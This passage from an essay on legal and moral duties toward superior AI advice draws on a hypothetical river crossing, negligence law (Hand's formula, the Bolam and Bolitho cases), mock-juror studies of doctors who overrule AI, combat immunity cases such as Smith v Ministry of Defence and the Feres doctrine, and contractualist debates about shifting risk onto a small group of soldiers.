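Hand gave a more general test in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The barge Anna C broke loose from a pier after two men from a tug failed to secure it properly. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, who looked after the barge, had been away for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner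 was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

Hand's answer was that failing to take adequate precautions is negligent if their burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. For example, if a barge had a 1 per cent chance of breaking loose and doing $100,000 of damage, its owner should be willing to spend up to $1,000 to prevent it. Hand put no figures into the formula, and he said that no general rule could settle when a bargee must be aboard. He said the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", but he thought it fair to expect someone on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

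At the river, the precaution is to use the AI's plan, and the loss it avoids is 18.5 expected deaths. On this test, the override is negligent if the burden of using the plan is smaller than that loss. The burden includes the time needed to check the plan and any military disadvantage, but the commander's dislike of taking advice from a machine adds almost nothing to it. If the AI's plan were two percentage points more likely to fail, and a failed crossing would lead to 500 more deaths later in the campaign, the burden would include 10 expected deaths.

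The burden also includes any lasting harm from deference. In the earlier example of a hundred deferrals, the *n*th deferral led to *n*/5 deaths in later operations. If that were true here, the burden would exceed 18.5 deaths from the 93rd deferral onwards, and overriding the AI would no longer be negligent. But the commander would need evidence that those deaths were likely, and she could not count them if exercises would keep her staff in practice with less harm.

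Under this test, a duty to consult requires much less evidence. Suppose reading the AI's plan would delay the crossing by an hour, adding 0.5 expected deaths, and adopting a better plan would save 18.5 lives. Reading the plan is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 3 per cent chance that it will lead the commander to a better decision, even if she doesn't know whether the AI is usually right.

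Courts seldom make calculations like these. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that Hand's formula is not part of English law, though English judges weigh similar factors along with the social value of what the defendant was doing. They also judge the risk by what people could have known at the time, so the commander's fault depends on whether she had good reason to believe the figure of 18.5, even if later evidence confirms it.

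### Doctors who don't use AI and doctors who disagree with it

Lawyers have analysed liability for ignoring superior AI most fully in medicine. A doctor might be liable for not running a scan through software that would have found a tumour, or for using the software and deciding its warning was wrong.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predict in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that American malpractice law will come to require AI for some kinds of diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than doctors. Courts used to excuse doctors who followed the custom of their profession, but courts in many American states have moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do. New technology can change what is reasonable quite quickly. In 1910, a court in Washington state refused to treat the lack of an X-ray as conclusive proof of negligence, but by 1961 the duty to X-ray an injury was well established.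 In 1974, Washington's supreme court held eye doctors liable for not giving a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although their profession did not routinely test people that young.

Froomkin and colleagues argue that a doctor who overrides a superior AI will take "a terrible malpractice risk". A doctor and an AI together might do better than either alone, in which case the law would require both. But if the AI alone became as good as the two together, using it alone would satisfy the law. Hospitals would then need fewer specialists, and eventually there might be too few to notice the AI's mistakes or to produce new data for it to learn from. They therefore want the law to require meaningful participation by a doctor, even though this would be expensive.

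Their precedents support the first prediction better than the second. A doctor who ordered an X-ray still read it herself, and the glaucoma case was about a test the doctors hadn't given. Neither precedent established a duty to accept a diagnosis. Requiring a new technology too early is also risky. Early studies suggested that electronically monitoring babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths during birth. Later studies undermined that claim, but juries kept finding doctors liable for using the monitors improperly or not at all.

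Froomkin and colleagues give an example of why a doctor might be right to disagree with an AI. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia was generally more accurate than older models, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a doctor who followed the network's advice would have treated them as outpatients. The convoy software in Iraq made a similar error.

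Berz argues that doctors have no duty to use an AI, or to follow its advice, just because it does better on average. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor treating the patient, and it may do badly for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. She thinks doctors have a duty to use a tool only when regulators have approved it, an expert body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors know enough about its limits to use it sensibly. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to explain why, and "mere unease" would not be enough.

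Berz would also require that a doctor be able to understand, in medical terms, why the AI made a recommendation before she could have a duty to follow it. Even then, the doctor could depart from it for a good reason, and Berz uses two English cases to explain what counts as one. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. English courts also expect doctors who depart from established protocols to explain why, and they may hold missing records against whoever should have kept them.

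The requirement that doctors understand the recommendation is the most doubtful part of her account. Doctors prescribe drugs on the strength of trials without following every detail of how the drugs work. Berz replies that regulators test drugs to clearer standards than they test AI. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for today's systems, but better trials could answer it even if the software remained opaque. A superior AI strategist would by definition already have that evidence in its favor. Its user would still need to know when the evidence applied to the case at hand, and an explanation could help.

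None of the rulings Berz relies on concerns AI, so her account is partly a prediction, like that of Froomkin and colleagues. She concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. The American law professor Sara Gerke said in Medical Economics (2025) that the safest course for now was to use AI to confirm a doctor's judgement, not to replace it. She expected jurors' idea of reasonable care to change as the tools improved.

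### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might react. They gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and providing standard care gave her no similar protection.

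Legal scholars had worried that doctors would ignore good but unusual advice for fear of being sued. The results give some reason to think jurors would be more tolerant. If officers judged each other similarly, a commander who followed a surprising plan might not be in much more trouble than if she had rejected it. But in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer advised doctors who strongly believed the AI was wrong not to follow it, because rejecting its advice could prevent harm.

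An experiment from 2025 is closer to the override at the river. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. The jurors sided with the patient half the time when the AI had also missed the bleed, and notably more often when the AI had found it. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When both had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third among jurors told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

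Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study from the same line of research. In the case that mock jurors considered, the AI flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist concluded that there was none. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury. Nearly 75 per cent of the jurors found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care if she looked at the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53 per cent if she had first read it by herself and then again with the AI's result.

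The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for taking more care. A commander could take similar care by having her staff plan the crossing first and then reconsidering that plan after reading the AI's. But more than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who had looked twice, so this care may not be enough to protect a commander from blame if she overrides an AI that turns out to be right.

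These studies are weak evidence of what courts will do. Participants read a short description, while real jurors deliberate after hearing experts argue, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Still, *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that the prospect of a lawsuit is likely to influence doctors deciding whether to follow AI advice, and the hospitals and developers that provide the tools. A hospital's lawyers might tell its doctors never to overrule the software, even if no court had required this.

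### How far this reaches a commander

Military lawyers apply a similar test to commanders by asking whether a reasonable commander in the same position, with the information available at the time, could have made the same decision. According to a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, this test still applies when an AI recommends a strike. But published Australian doctrine does not yet explain how to apply it. The defence department's AI policy of March 2026 contains principles but no operational standard. Australia's allies use phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which do not specify when rejecting an AI's advice would be unreasonable.

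The article describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an allied force's AI, with a reported confidence of 0.94. She has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for her legal officer's advice, and doesn't know whether the ally's standard applies or her own country's. She improvises a procedure. The strike goes well, but the article treats this as luck, since the next commander might improvise a worse procedure.

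Custom can't settle what is reasonable here. A *Bolam* defence depends on a responsible body of professional opinion, and no officers have had years of experience with a superior AI strategist. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the lack of a custom would not excuse an army for neglecting a cheap and reliable tool. Hand could compare the masters in that case with others who had faced the same weather on the same night, but an inquiry into the river crossing would rarely find such a close comparison. It could instead give both plans to twenty experienced officers without telling them what happened. If nearly all chose the AI's plan, that would be evidence against the commander, although a minority with a sound reason for choosing hers might still support her defence.

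The article in The Cove suggests several procedures that units could try. Before authorising a strike, the commander would confirm which model had recommended it, how confident the model was and where its data came from. Riskier strikes would need a second officer's approval, and the legal officer would use evidence independent of the AI to check whether the target was lawful. The unit would keep a record for later review. These procedures would make commanders consult carefully and account for what they do, but would not oblige them to follow the AI, and the article ends by reminding commanders that they can say no.

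This doesn't show that armies would reject a duty to comply with a safer plan. The article deals with strikes, where the main risk is that a commander will approve an attack too readily, and refusing usually spares the people on the target list. At the river, refusing the AI's plan exposes more people to danger. An army that recorded only the recommendations its officers accepted would learn nothing about harmful overrides, so it would also have to require officers to give reasons for refusals.

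Negligence law could also clarify what a duty to give reasons requires. Even a reason that responsible officers accepted would have to make sense on the evidence, as *Bolitho* requires of medical opinion. "I have always done it this way" would fail that test, but a warning from the commander's engineers about a weak bridge would probably pass.

Defenders of a duty to comply can object that this is too lenient. Overriding the AI for a sensible-sounding reason can still cause more deaths than it prevents, especially if the AI is right in 19 of 20 disagreements, and an army that allowed hundreds of such overrides could lose many lives. The best reply is that a reason can stop being reasonable as evidence accumulates. If records showed that commanders who distrusted a bridge were nearly always wrong, later commanders could no longer rely on that distrust without checking the bridge. For that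 kind of decision, a duty to give reasons would come close to a duty to comply.

The commander could not be at fault for ignoring such a record unless it existed. If she knew her army had approved the AI for crossings like hers, and could give no reason for preferring the staff's plan, she would be negligent by ordinary standards. If her engineers had warned her about the bridge and there was no time to inspect it, she would have a good defence, even if the bridge later proved sound.

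## Whether soldiers can hold the state to a duty of care in war

Suppose a soldier dies at the river under the staff's plan, and his widow can show that the commander had no good reason to reject the AI's plan. The commander was negligent by ordinary standards, but the widow would probably still lose in a British or Australian court. Judges there hold that nobody owes a duty of care for what they do during actual combat, a rule known as combat immunity. The limits of this rule determine which of an army's decisions about planning software a soldier could challenge.

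### From a collision at sea to a howitzer in the desert

In the early hours of 3 September 1940, the Australian warship Adelaide collided with a merchant ship, the Coptic, off New South Wales. Both were sailing without lights, as wartime orders required, and the navy had set the Coptic's course. The Coptic's owners sued the government, alleging that the warship had been going too fast and keeping a poor look-out. The government replied that the Adelaide had been on active operations against the enemy.

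In *Shaw Savill and Albion Company Limited v The Commonwealth* (1940), the High Court of Australia agreed that a negligence claim over a collision with a warship had to fail if the warship was engaged in active operations against the enemy. Justice Starke thought that courts could not judge acts of war, at least while the war lasted, because "war cannot be controlled or conducted by judicial tribunals". The other four judges held that forces fighting the enemy owe nobody a duty of care. A careless officer could still have breached a duty under Starke's reasoning, even though no court could enforce it, but the majority's reasoning means that the officer had no such legal duty.

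The rule had limits from the start. Justice Dixon, in the majority, thought a warship heading for her anchorage had to take care even in wartime. The judges also refused to take the navy's word that the Adelaide had been on active operations, and the government eventually lost the case because of her captain's navigation.

The leading British case came from the 1991 Gulf War. Richard Mulcahy was in a gun crew in Saudi Arabia that was firing a howitzer into Iraq. According to his account, summarised in The Independent's *No duty of care owed to soldier in wartime* (1996), his sergeant sent him to the front of the gun for water and then negligently fired it, damaging his hearing. The Ministry of Defence accepted that such an injury was foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal ruled that it was not "fair, just and reasonable" to impose a duty of care. The court held that soldiers owe each other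 no such duty while engaging the enemy, and that the ministry did not have to maintain a safe system of work in "battle conditions". Mulcahy's barrister objected that a BBC crew had been filming at the time and that there was, The Independent reported, "no danger at all".

Parliament had given ministers another way to block Mulcahy's claim. From 1947, British soldiers generally couldn't sue over injuries that other soldiers caused on duty. A 1987 Act lifted this ban but let ministers restore it for warlike operations abroad. They did not restore it for the Gulf War, so Mulcahy lost under a rule that judges had made.

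Judges have defended that rule by arguing that courts are badly placed to second-guess a battle and that officers who feared lawsuits would command too cautiously. The House of Lords had reasoned similarly about the police when the family of the Yorkshire Ripper's last victim sued them for failing to catch him sooner. It held that the police had owed her no duty of care. It thought liability might put detectives in a "detrimentally defensive frame of mind", and that fighting such claims would take them away from preventing crime.

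### Land Rovers and tanks in Iraq

It was still unclear how far back from the fighting the immunity reached. The UK Supreme Court addressed that question in *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), which concerned two groups of claims from Iraq.

One group of claims arose from the advance on Basra in March 2003. Just after midnight, a British tank commander saw hot spots through his thermal sights and got permission to fire. He had lost his bearings, and the hot spots were men on top of another British Challenger tank. His second shell killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke. Allbutt's widow and two injured soldiers blamed the ministry, not the crew that fired. They argued that it should have given the tanks devices to tell friend from foe and show crews which way they were pointing, and trained soldiers better to recognise friendly vehicles.

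The other claims concerned the Snatch Land Rover, a lightly armoured vehicle that gave little or no protection against roadside bombs. Private Phillip Hewett was driving one in Al Amarah in July 2005 when a bomb killed him and two others. Another soldier had died in a Snatch seven weeks earlier. Hewett's vehicle had no electronic equipment for jamming bombs. In February 2006 a bomb killed Private Lee Ellis and his captain in a Snatch that had a jammer but lacked a new part for it. The army fitted that part to the camp's other Snatches within days.

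The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims without a trial, but the Supreme Court refused by four votes to three. Lord Hope, writing for the majority, thought judges should interpret combat immunity narrowly and extend it only if they had to. Officers who choose equipment or train soldiers have "time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment", so it is reasonable to expect them to take care. The tank claims could therefore go to trial. The Ellis negligence claim could too, but the immunity might apply to it if the judge found that local commanders had made the relevant decisions during active operations.

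The families of Hewett and Ellis also relied on the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It requires states to have rules and systems that protect life, which can extend to training and equipment. States must also take practicable steps when they know that someone is in real and immediate danger. All seven judges agreed that the Convention covers British soldiers abroad. Lord Hope reasoned that soldiers give up "almost total control over their lives to the state", which resembles Simpson's argument that officers owe soldiers care in return for their obedience.

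Hope thought that claims under Article 2 would usually fail if they were about high-level decisions closely tied to politics, or about what people did in contact with the enemy. Courts would have to judge claims in the "middle ground" case by case, giving commanders very wide discretion. He warned the families that it was "far from clear" they would win.

Lord Mance, dissenting, doubted that a court could separate questions about equipment from questions about combat. The tank claimants alleged that, some 12 hours before the shooting, a major had learned where the other tanks were and told no one. The ministry could answer that his silence had caused the deaths, rather than the missing devices, and a court would then have to judge what officers did in battle. Mance also found it odd to protect soldiers at the front and policymakers in London from claims, but not the middle-ranking officers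 between them.

Mance also worried about hindsight. Between 1912 and 1916 an Australian engineer, Lancelot de Mole, repeatedly offered the War Office a design for a tank. A commission later judged it better in some respects than the tank Britain first used. Mance asked whether many First World War casualties would have been avoided if the War Office had seen the design's value, a question he thought unsuitable for a court. Families who sued over a planning system that the ministry had turned down would be asking a court much the same question.

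Lord Carnwath agreed with Mance about the tanks but would have let the Land Rover claims continue. Major combat had ended by then, and the families alleged that the army had failed to take readily available steps against a known danger.

#### What followed

Critics thought the ruling went too far. *The judicialisation of war?* (Scorer, 2013) reports one observer's fear that soldiers might obtain injunctions to halt operations. The Land Rover claims ended in a settlement, and in 2017 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, apologised to the families for the delay in bringing in better-protected vehicles.

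The Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 restricted late claims over deaths and injuries in operations abroad, but did not redefine combat immunity. Judges can normally let a late claim proceed, but under the Act they cannot do so for a negligence claim brought more than six years after the injury or after the claimant learned its cause, whichever is later. A human rights claim must be brought within six years of the event or one year of the claimant learning about it, whichever is later. The Hewett and Ellis families sued within about three years, so these limits would not have stopped them. But if an army kept a rejected plan secret for decades, a widow who then found out about it would have only a year to bring a human rights claim.

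### The American rule

American soldiers have far less chance of suing their government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court added an exception for injuries to service members that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service" (quoted in Reason, 2025). One reason for this exception, known as the Feres doctrine, is that lawsuits would lead civilian judges to second-guess military decisions and could damage discipline.

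The doctrine applies well beyond battle. Air Force Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck died when a civilian government employee hit him with a government van. The driver pleaded guilty to criminal negligence, but the lower courts dismissed a claim by Beck's widow. On 24 November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. Clarence Thomas (2025), dissenting in *Beck v. United States*, criticised the lower courts' "expansive reading" of the doctrine. According to SCOTUSblog's *Beck v. United States* (2025), Neil Gorsuch would also have taken the case. *'Indefensible': Justice Thomas Slams Feres Doctrine* (2025) reports that Thomas had called the doctrine "indefensible" nine months earlier, when the court turned away a similar appeal.

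Declining to hear an appeal leaves the rule in force without endorsing it. Scacchi and Levine (2026) were still calling for change in August 2026, in *Policymaking from the bench has harmed servicemembers for more than 75 years*. As things stand, an American soldier could not sue the government for failing to buy a planning system or for ignoring the system's advice.

#### Suing the supplier

Soldiers may have more success suing contractors than suing the state. In 2016, a man who worked for the contractor Fluor set off a suicide bomb at an American base in Afghanistan and wounded Winston Hencely, a soldier. The Army blamed Fluor for failing to supervise the man. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, the US Supreme Court ruled in April 2026 that Hencely could sue under state law, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. According to the law firm Faegre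 Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, federal law blocks such claims only where the government directed the contractor to engage in the conduct at issue. Samuel Alito, one of three dissenters, asked whether a state may regulate security on a base "in an active warzone", as Minnesota Lawyer's *Supreme Court allows soldier to sue contractor over suicide bombing* (2026) reports.

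The same reasoning could apply to an AI company. If it skipped a test that its contract required, and its planner then sent troops onto a bridge that could not hold them, the injured might be able to sue. If the army had ordered the setting that caused the mistake, the company would have a defence. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their risks and prices. AI suppliers might also ask for more detailed government instructions to protect themselves.

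An American soldier harmed because a commander followed a bad AI plan might be able to sue the AI's supplier. If the commander instead overrides a good plan, a soldier harmed as a result could have nobody to sue, because the supplier's plan was the safer one.

### Buying a planner, ignoring it and planning months ahead

In Britain, much would depend on when the army made its mistake. If it owned a proven planning system and had given it to every brigade but one, a soldier in the brigade left out would have a claim rather like the one about the missing part on Ellis's jammer. If the army failed to train a staff to use the system, the claim would resemble the tank claimants' complaint about training. A ministry that had never bought the system would be less exposed to a claim, because judges tend to leave spending priorities to politicians.

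Mance's objection would still be a problem for the soldier's case. To win, the soldier would have to show that the commander would probably have used the safer plan if she had had the software. The court would have to decide what she would have done at the river, and the ministry could point out that she usually ignored advice from machines.

If a commander had the software and rejected its plan while fighting, combat immunity would almost certainly defeat a negligence claim. Soldiers might therefore be able to enforce a duty to provide the AI's advice, but not a duty to follow it. A ministry could protect itself from such claims by buying the system, even if it let commanders ignore the advice.

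A campaign planned months ahead falls between these cases, and judges have disagreed about it. Justice Owen, the first judge in the Iraq cases, held that the immunity covers planning for the particular operation in which someone is hurt, but not planning in general. Lord Hope thought this "too loosely expressed", because it could cover steps taken far from the operation and long before it. His reason for allowing the equipment claims also applies to staff officers at their desks in peacetime, because they have time to think. But the tank claimants' own barrister conceded that nobody can sue over tactical decisions, wherever officers make them, and rejecting a plan for a crossing seems tactical.

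Whether a claim succeeds probably depends on the kind of decision. If a general rejected the AI's campaign plan because an allied government disliked it, judges would treat the decision as political. A claimant would have the strongest case if a brigade staff spent three months preparing one crossing and discarded a safer plan without recording why. The staff would not have been under fire, and the choice would have involved little high policy. Even then, the court would allow for how unpredictable the enemy was, so a sincere and sensible reason for preferring the staff's plan would probably be enough to defeat the claim.

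### Civilians on the far bank

Foreign civilians often face higher barriers. Combat immunity applies to their claims too, since under Dixon's rule forces fighting the enemy owe no duty of care to anyone. They may also fall outside the Convention. When the families of six Iraqi civilians sued over deaths in Basra, the House of Lords held in 2007 that the Convention covered only Baha Mousa, who had died in a British detention unit. The European Court of Human Rights took a broader view in 2011, because Britain had been responsible for security in the city during the occupation. A family shelled during an invasion, before any occupation, would have a harder case. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country.

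Civilians have had more success with claims about harm done after the fighting was over. In a 2004 case about two civilians whom British peacekeepers shot dead in Kosovo, an English judge held that the soldiers had owed them a duty of care. He considered the difficulty of the soldiers' job when deciding how much care they had to take.

British soldiers can use the Convention because they put their lives under the state's control. The civilians on the far bank may have no claim, because the state that endangers them has no authority over them. This result is uncomfortable because the civilians never agreed to any risk.

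### When no court will enforce the duty

A soldier who loses in court may still have been wronged, because most of the reasons for the immunity are not reasons to think he was owed nothing. Judges may be unable to reconstruct a battle, and trials may take officers away from their work, but these are reasons to keep the dispute out of court. Mulcahy says his sergeant sent him to the front of a loaded gun and then fired it. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim, but it would be strange to tell him that he therefore had no complaint against the sergeant. In one of the police cases, Lord Brown called the loss of a claim "a price to be paid by individuals" for the good of the community, which suggests that they are giving something up.

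The worry that officers will command defensively is harder to limit to lawsuits, because fear of moral blame can also make them cautious. If soldiers could sue over overrides but not over decisions to follow the AI, commanders would have an incentive to follow it every time, just as they would if they had to justify only their overrides. Someone who believes that an override can wrong soldiers therefore has a good reason not to let them sue over it.

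Planning software weakens the argument that courts aren't competent to judge a commander's decisions. The AI's plan, the commander's plan and the forecasts for each would be written down before the battle, so a judge would not have to imagine what a more careful commander might have planned. But the judge would still have to decide whether the commander's doubts about the AI's plan were reasonable.

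British soldiers and their families can get help without suing. A compensation scheme pays them at fixed rates, whether or not anyone was at fault, and inquests examine how soldiers died. But because the payment is the same for bad luck as for carelessness, it isn't an admission that anyone did wrong. Fallon's letter came closer to being one, though no court had found the ministry at fault. An independent inquiry after the war could acknowledge wrongful overrides, and could also hear from people in the town across the river, who may have no other way to get an answer.

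## Whether saving more lives justifies moving risk from some people to others

Under the AI's plan at the river, 39.5 soldiers are expected to die, but that total doesn't show who would bear the danger. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 soldiers cross first in small boats and draw the enemy's fire, while the rest cross almost unopposed a mile upstream. The staff's plan spreads the danger evenly.

| | Staff's plan | AI's plan |
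|---|---|---|
| Risk of death for each of the 950 | 5% | 1% |
| Risk of death for each of the 50 | 5% | 60% |
| Expected deaths among the 950 | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected deaths among the 50 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Total expected deaths | 50 | 39.5 |

Compared with the staff's plan, the AI's plan is expected to save 38 more lives among the 950 and lose 27.5 more among the 50, for a net saving of 10.5. By overriding the AI, the commander would protect the 50 soldiers from a very large risk but leave the 950 at somewhat greater risk than under the AI's plan. The 950 might still complain, but the 50 could have made a stronger complaint if she had followed the AI.

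### Adding up lives and comparing complaints

If only the total number of deaths matters, the commander should choose the AI's plan. But by the same reasoning, she should send 39 soldiers to certain death if that made the crossing safe for the other 961.

Simpson and Müller discuss a similar problem from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the other million, which leaves 11. Simpson and Müller think the second policy is objectionable unless a further reason supports it, because it endangers some people to make others safer. The AI's plan makes the risk to the 50 twelve times as high.

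The philosopher John Taurek went further and doubted that numbers matter in themselves. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin, because each of the six stands to lose only his own life and nobody suffers five deaths. On this view, the net saving of 10.5 lives is no reason in itself to choose the AI's plan.

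A common reply to Taurek starts with one person on each side, where a coin toss seems fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can object that his life has made no difference to the decision. Taurek made an exception that matters for armies. A coastguard captain might have a duty to sail to the larger of two stranded groups if everyone would have accepted that policy before knowing which group they would be in.

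Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the commander can decide without adding up lives or tossing a coin. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time, so many small objections can't combine to outweigh a large one. Each of the 50 can object that the AI's plan raises his risk by 55 percentage points. Each of the 950 can object that the staff's plan leaves his risk 4 points higher than it needs to be. Each of the 50 has a far stronger objection than any of the 950, so the commander should choose the staff's plan.

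Applied strictly, this method would reject a plan that cut the risk of death for 999 soldiers from 5 per cent to 1 but raised it for one other soldier from 5 per cent to 10. The plan would save about 40 lives, but that soldier's risk would rise by 5 percentage points, while nobody else's would fall by more than 4. It is hard to believe that his objection should be decisive. A more plausible view gives extra weight to a large burden on one person but does not give him a veto. On that view, the river is a hard case, because the AI's plan puts a very large burden on each of 50 people to save a net 10.5 lives.

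### Drawing lots for the dangerous places

The comparison changes if the commander fills the 50 places by a fair draw. Each soldier then has a 5 per cent chance of facing a 60 per cent risk, and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 1 per cent risk:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.95%

Before the draw, every soldier has a reason to prefer the AI's plan, because the staff's plan would give him a 5 per cent risk.

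Contractualists disagree about whether this settles the matter. Those who judge *ex ante* compare the risks people face beforehand, and those who judge *ex post* compare what actually happens to them. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. A parent thinking only of her own child might well choose the second, and Frick thinks a government may do so too. On a simple ex post view it may not, because about 1,000 children would die, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg.

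A third vaccine would also protect 999,000 children, but doctors know from genetic tests which 1,000 it would fail to protect. Frick thinks the government may not choose this one over the vaccine that saves everyone, because the 1,000 have nothing to gain from it. Critics find it odd that the answer should depend on what the doctors know. On this view, the AI's plan at the river might be acceptable while the names of the 50 were in a sealed envelope and unacceptable once somebody opened it. A commander could then avoid objections by deliberately not finding out whom she was endangering.

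Frick doesn't accept every lottery. Suppose doctors could save many children by drawing lots and performing fatal experiments on the losers. The scheme might improve every child's chances beforehand, but Frick thinks it would still be wrong, because the doctors would know whom they were killing when they began the experiments. He requires each step to be justifiable to each person when it is taken. The draw at the river would pass this test, but the order that followed might not, because by then the commander would know who the 50 were, and each of them could again object to an extra 55 points of risk.

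Defenders of the lottery can reply that soldiers who accept a draw, knowing that it improves their odds, can't fairly reject the result just because they lost. This reply is persuasive if the soldiers agreed to the draw, as Taurek's exception suggests, but less so if the commander imposed it. Even then, a fair draw would answer the losers' question, "Why me?", although they could still ask why anyone should face a 60 per cent risk.

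The families of those who died might also want compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of a justified risk should receive any. If the draw answered every complaint in advance, the army would seem to owe the bereaved nothing more. Most people would think it owed them a good deal, which suggests that both people's prospects and what actually happens to them matter.

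The ex post view has its own difficulties. Some soldiers will almost certainly die under either plan, and each of them loses his life, so the strongest complaints against the two plans are equal. If the commander breaks the tie by choosing the plan with fewer deaths, she is counting lives after all. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid nearly everything people do if applied to ordinary risks. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more hopeful about the ex ante view. He thinks it captures our intuitions in many cases where saving the greater number conflicts with helping those most at risk, but that it may be impossible to reconcile with all those intuitions.

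#### Who can take part in the draw

The calculation also assumes that any soldier could do the dangerous job. If the job needed trained boat crews, and only 100 soldiers had the training, each of them would have an even chance of being among the 50. His risk before the draw would be 30.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the staff's plan. The draw would lower the risk for everyone in it only if at least 738 soldiers could do the job.

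An army could train more people as boat crews or ask for volunteers. Volunteers would have less to complain about if they knew the odds and could refuse without being punished. If the army did neither, the draw would leave the trained soldiers with much the same complaint as if the AI had picked them by name.

### When nobody sees the risk move

The 50 can object only if somebody has noticed that the plan puts them in so much danger. Simpson warns that when a surprising plan makes some soldiers safer by putting others in more danger, for instance by holding back a bigger reserve, the others may never know. A platoon in the first boats can see that its job is dangerous, but it can't see that the staff would have spread the danger across the whole force.

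If the software reports only total deaths, the commander may not know how the danger is shared among the soldiers and civilians. Software designed to minimise that total won't spread the danger unless doing so saves lives. If one company was especially good at difficult crossings, the software might send it first every time until most of its soldiers were dead.

Armies could require a forecast for each unit as well as the total. A commander who saw the 60 per cent risk could then ask for a plan that put nobody above 12 per cent. Suppose the new plan gave 900 soldiers a 3.5 per cent risk and the other 100 a 12 per cent risk. Expected deaths would be 43.5, four more than under the AI's first plan but 6.5 fewer than under the staff's. A strict contractualist would still prefer the staff's plan, because the new one would raise the risk to each of the 100 by 7 points and lower it for each of the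 others by only 1.5. But most people would probably think the new plan was a reasonable compromise, and the commander could defend it to the 100 much more easily than the first plan to the 50.

### Saving soldiers at the expense of civilians

At the river, the AI's plan is expected to kill 12 civilians, compared with 20 under the staff's, so the commander doesn't have to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians. Suppose instead that the AI proposed shelling the far bank heavily before anyone crossed. Expected deaths would fall from 50 to 30 among soldiers but rise from 20 to 35 among civilians. The total would fall by five, but 15 more civilians would be expected to die so that 20 more soldiers could live.

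The law requires feasible precautions to spare civilians, but in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, Bohrer and Osiel find that it gives no clear answer about how far a state may go to protect its soldiers if more civilians will die as a result. The best-known moral debate about this began in 2005, when Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, proposed principles for fighting terrorism. According to Luban's *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), they argued that armies should put their soldiers' safety below that of their own state's civilians and of foreigners in territory the state effectively controls, but above that of civilians outside the state's control.

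In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) base this on what a state owes its soldiers, whom they regard as citizens in uniform. They argue that the state must be able to give a soldier a compelling justification for the danger of his mission, especially if it conscripted him. They also place the main responsibility for civilian deaths on terrorists who fight from among civilians, and ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour who chose not to leave. Their argument about responsibility would not apply to the river case if the enemy there were a regular army that kept away from the town.

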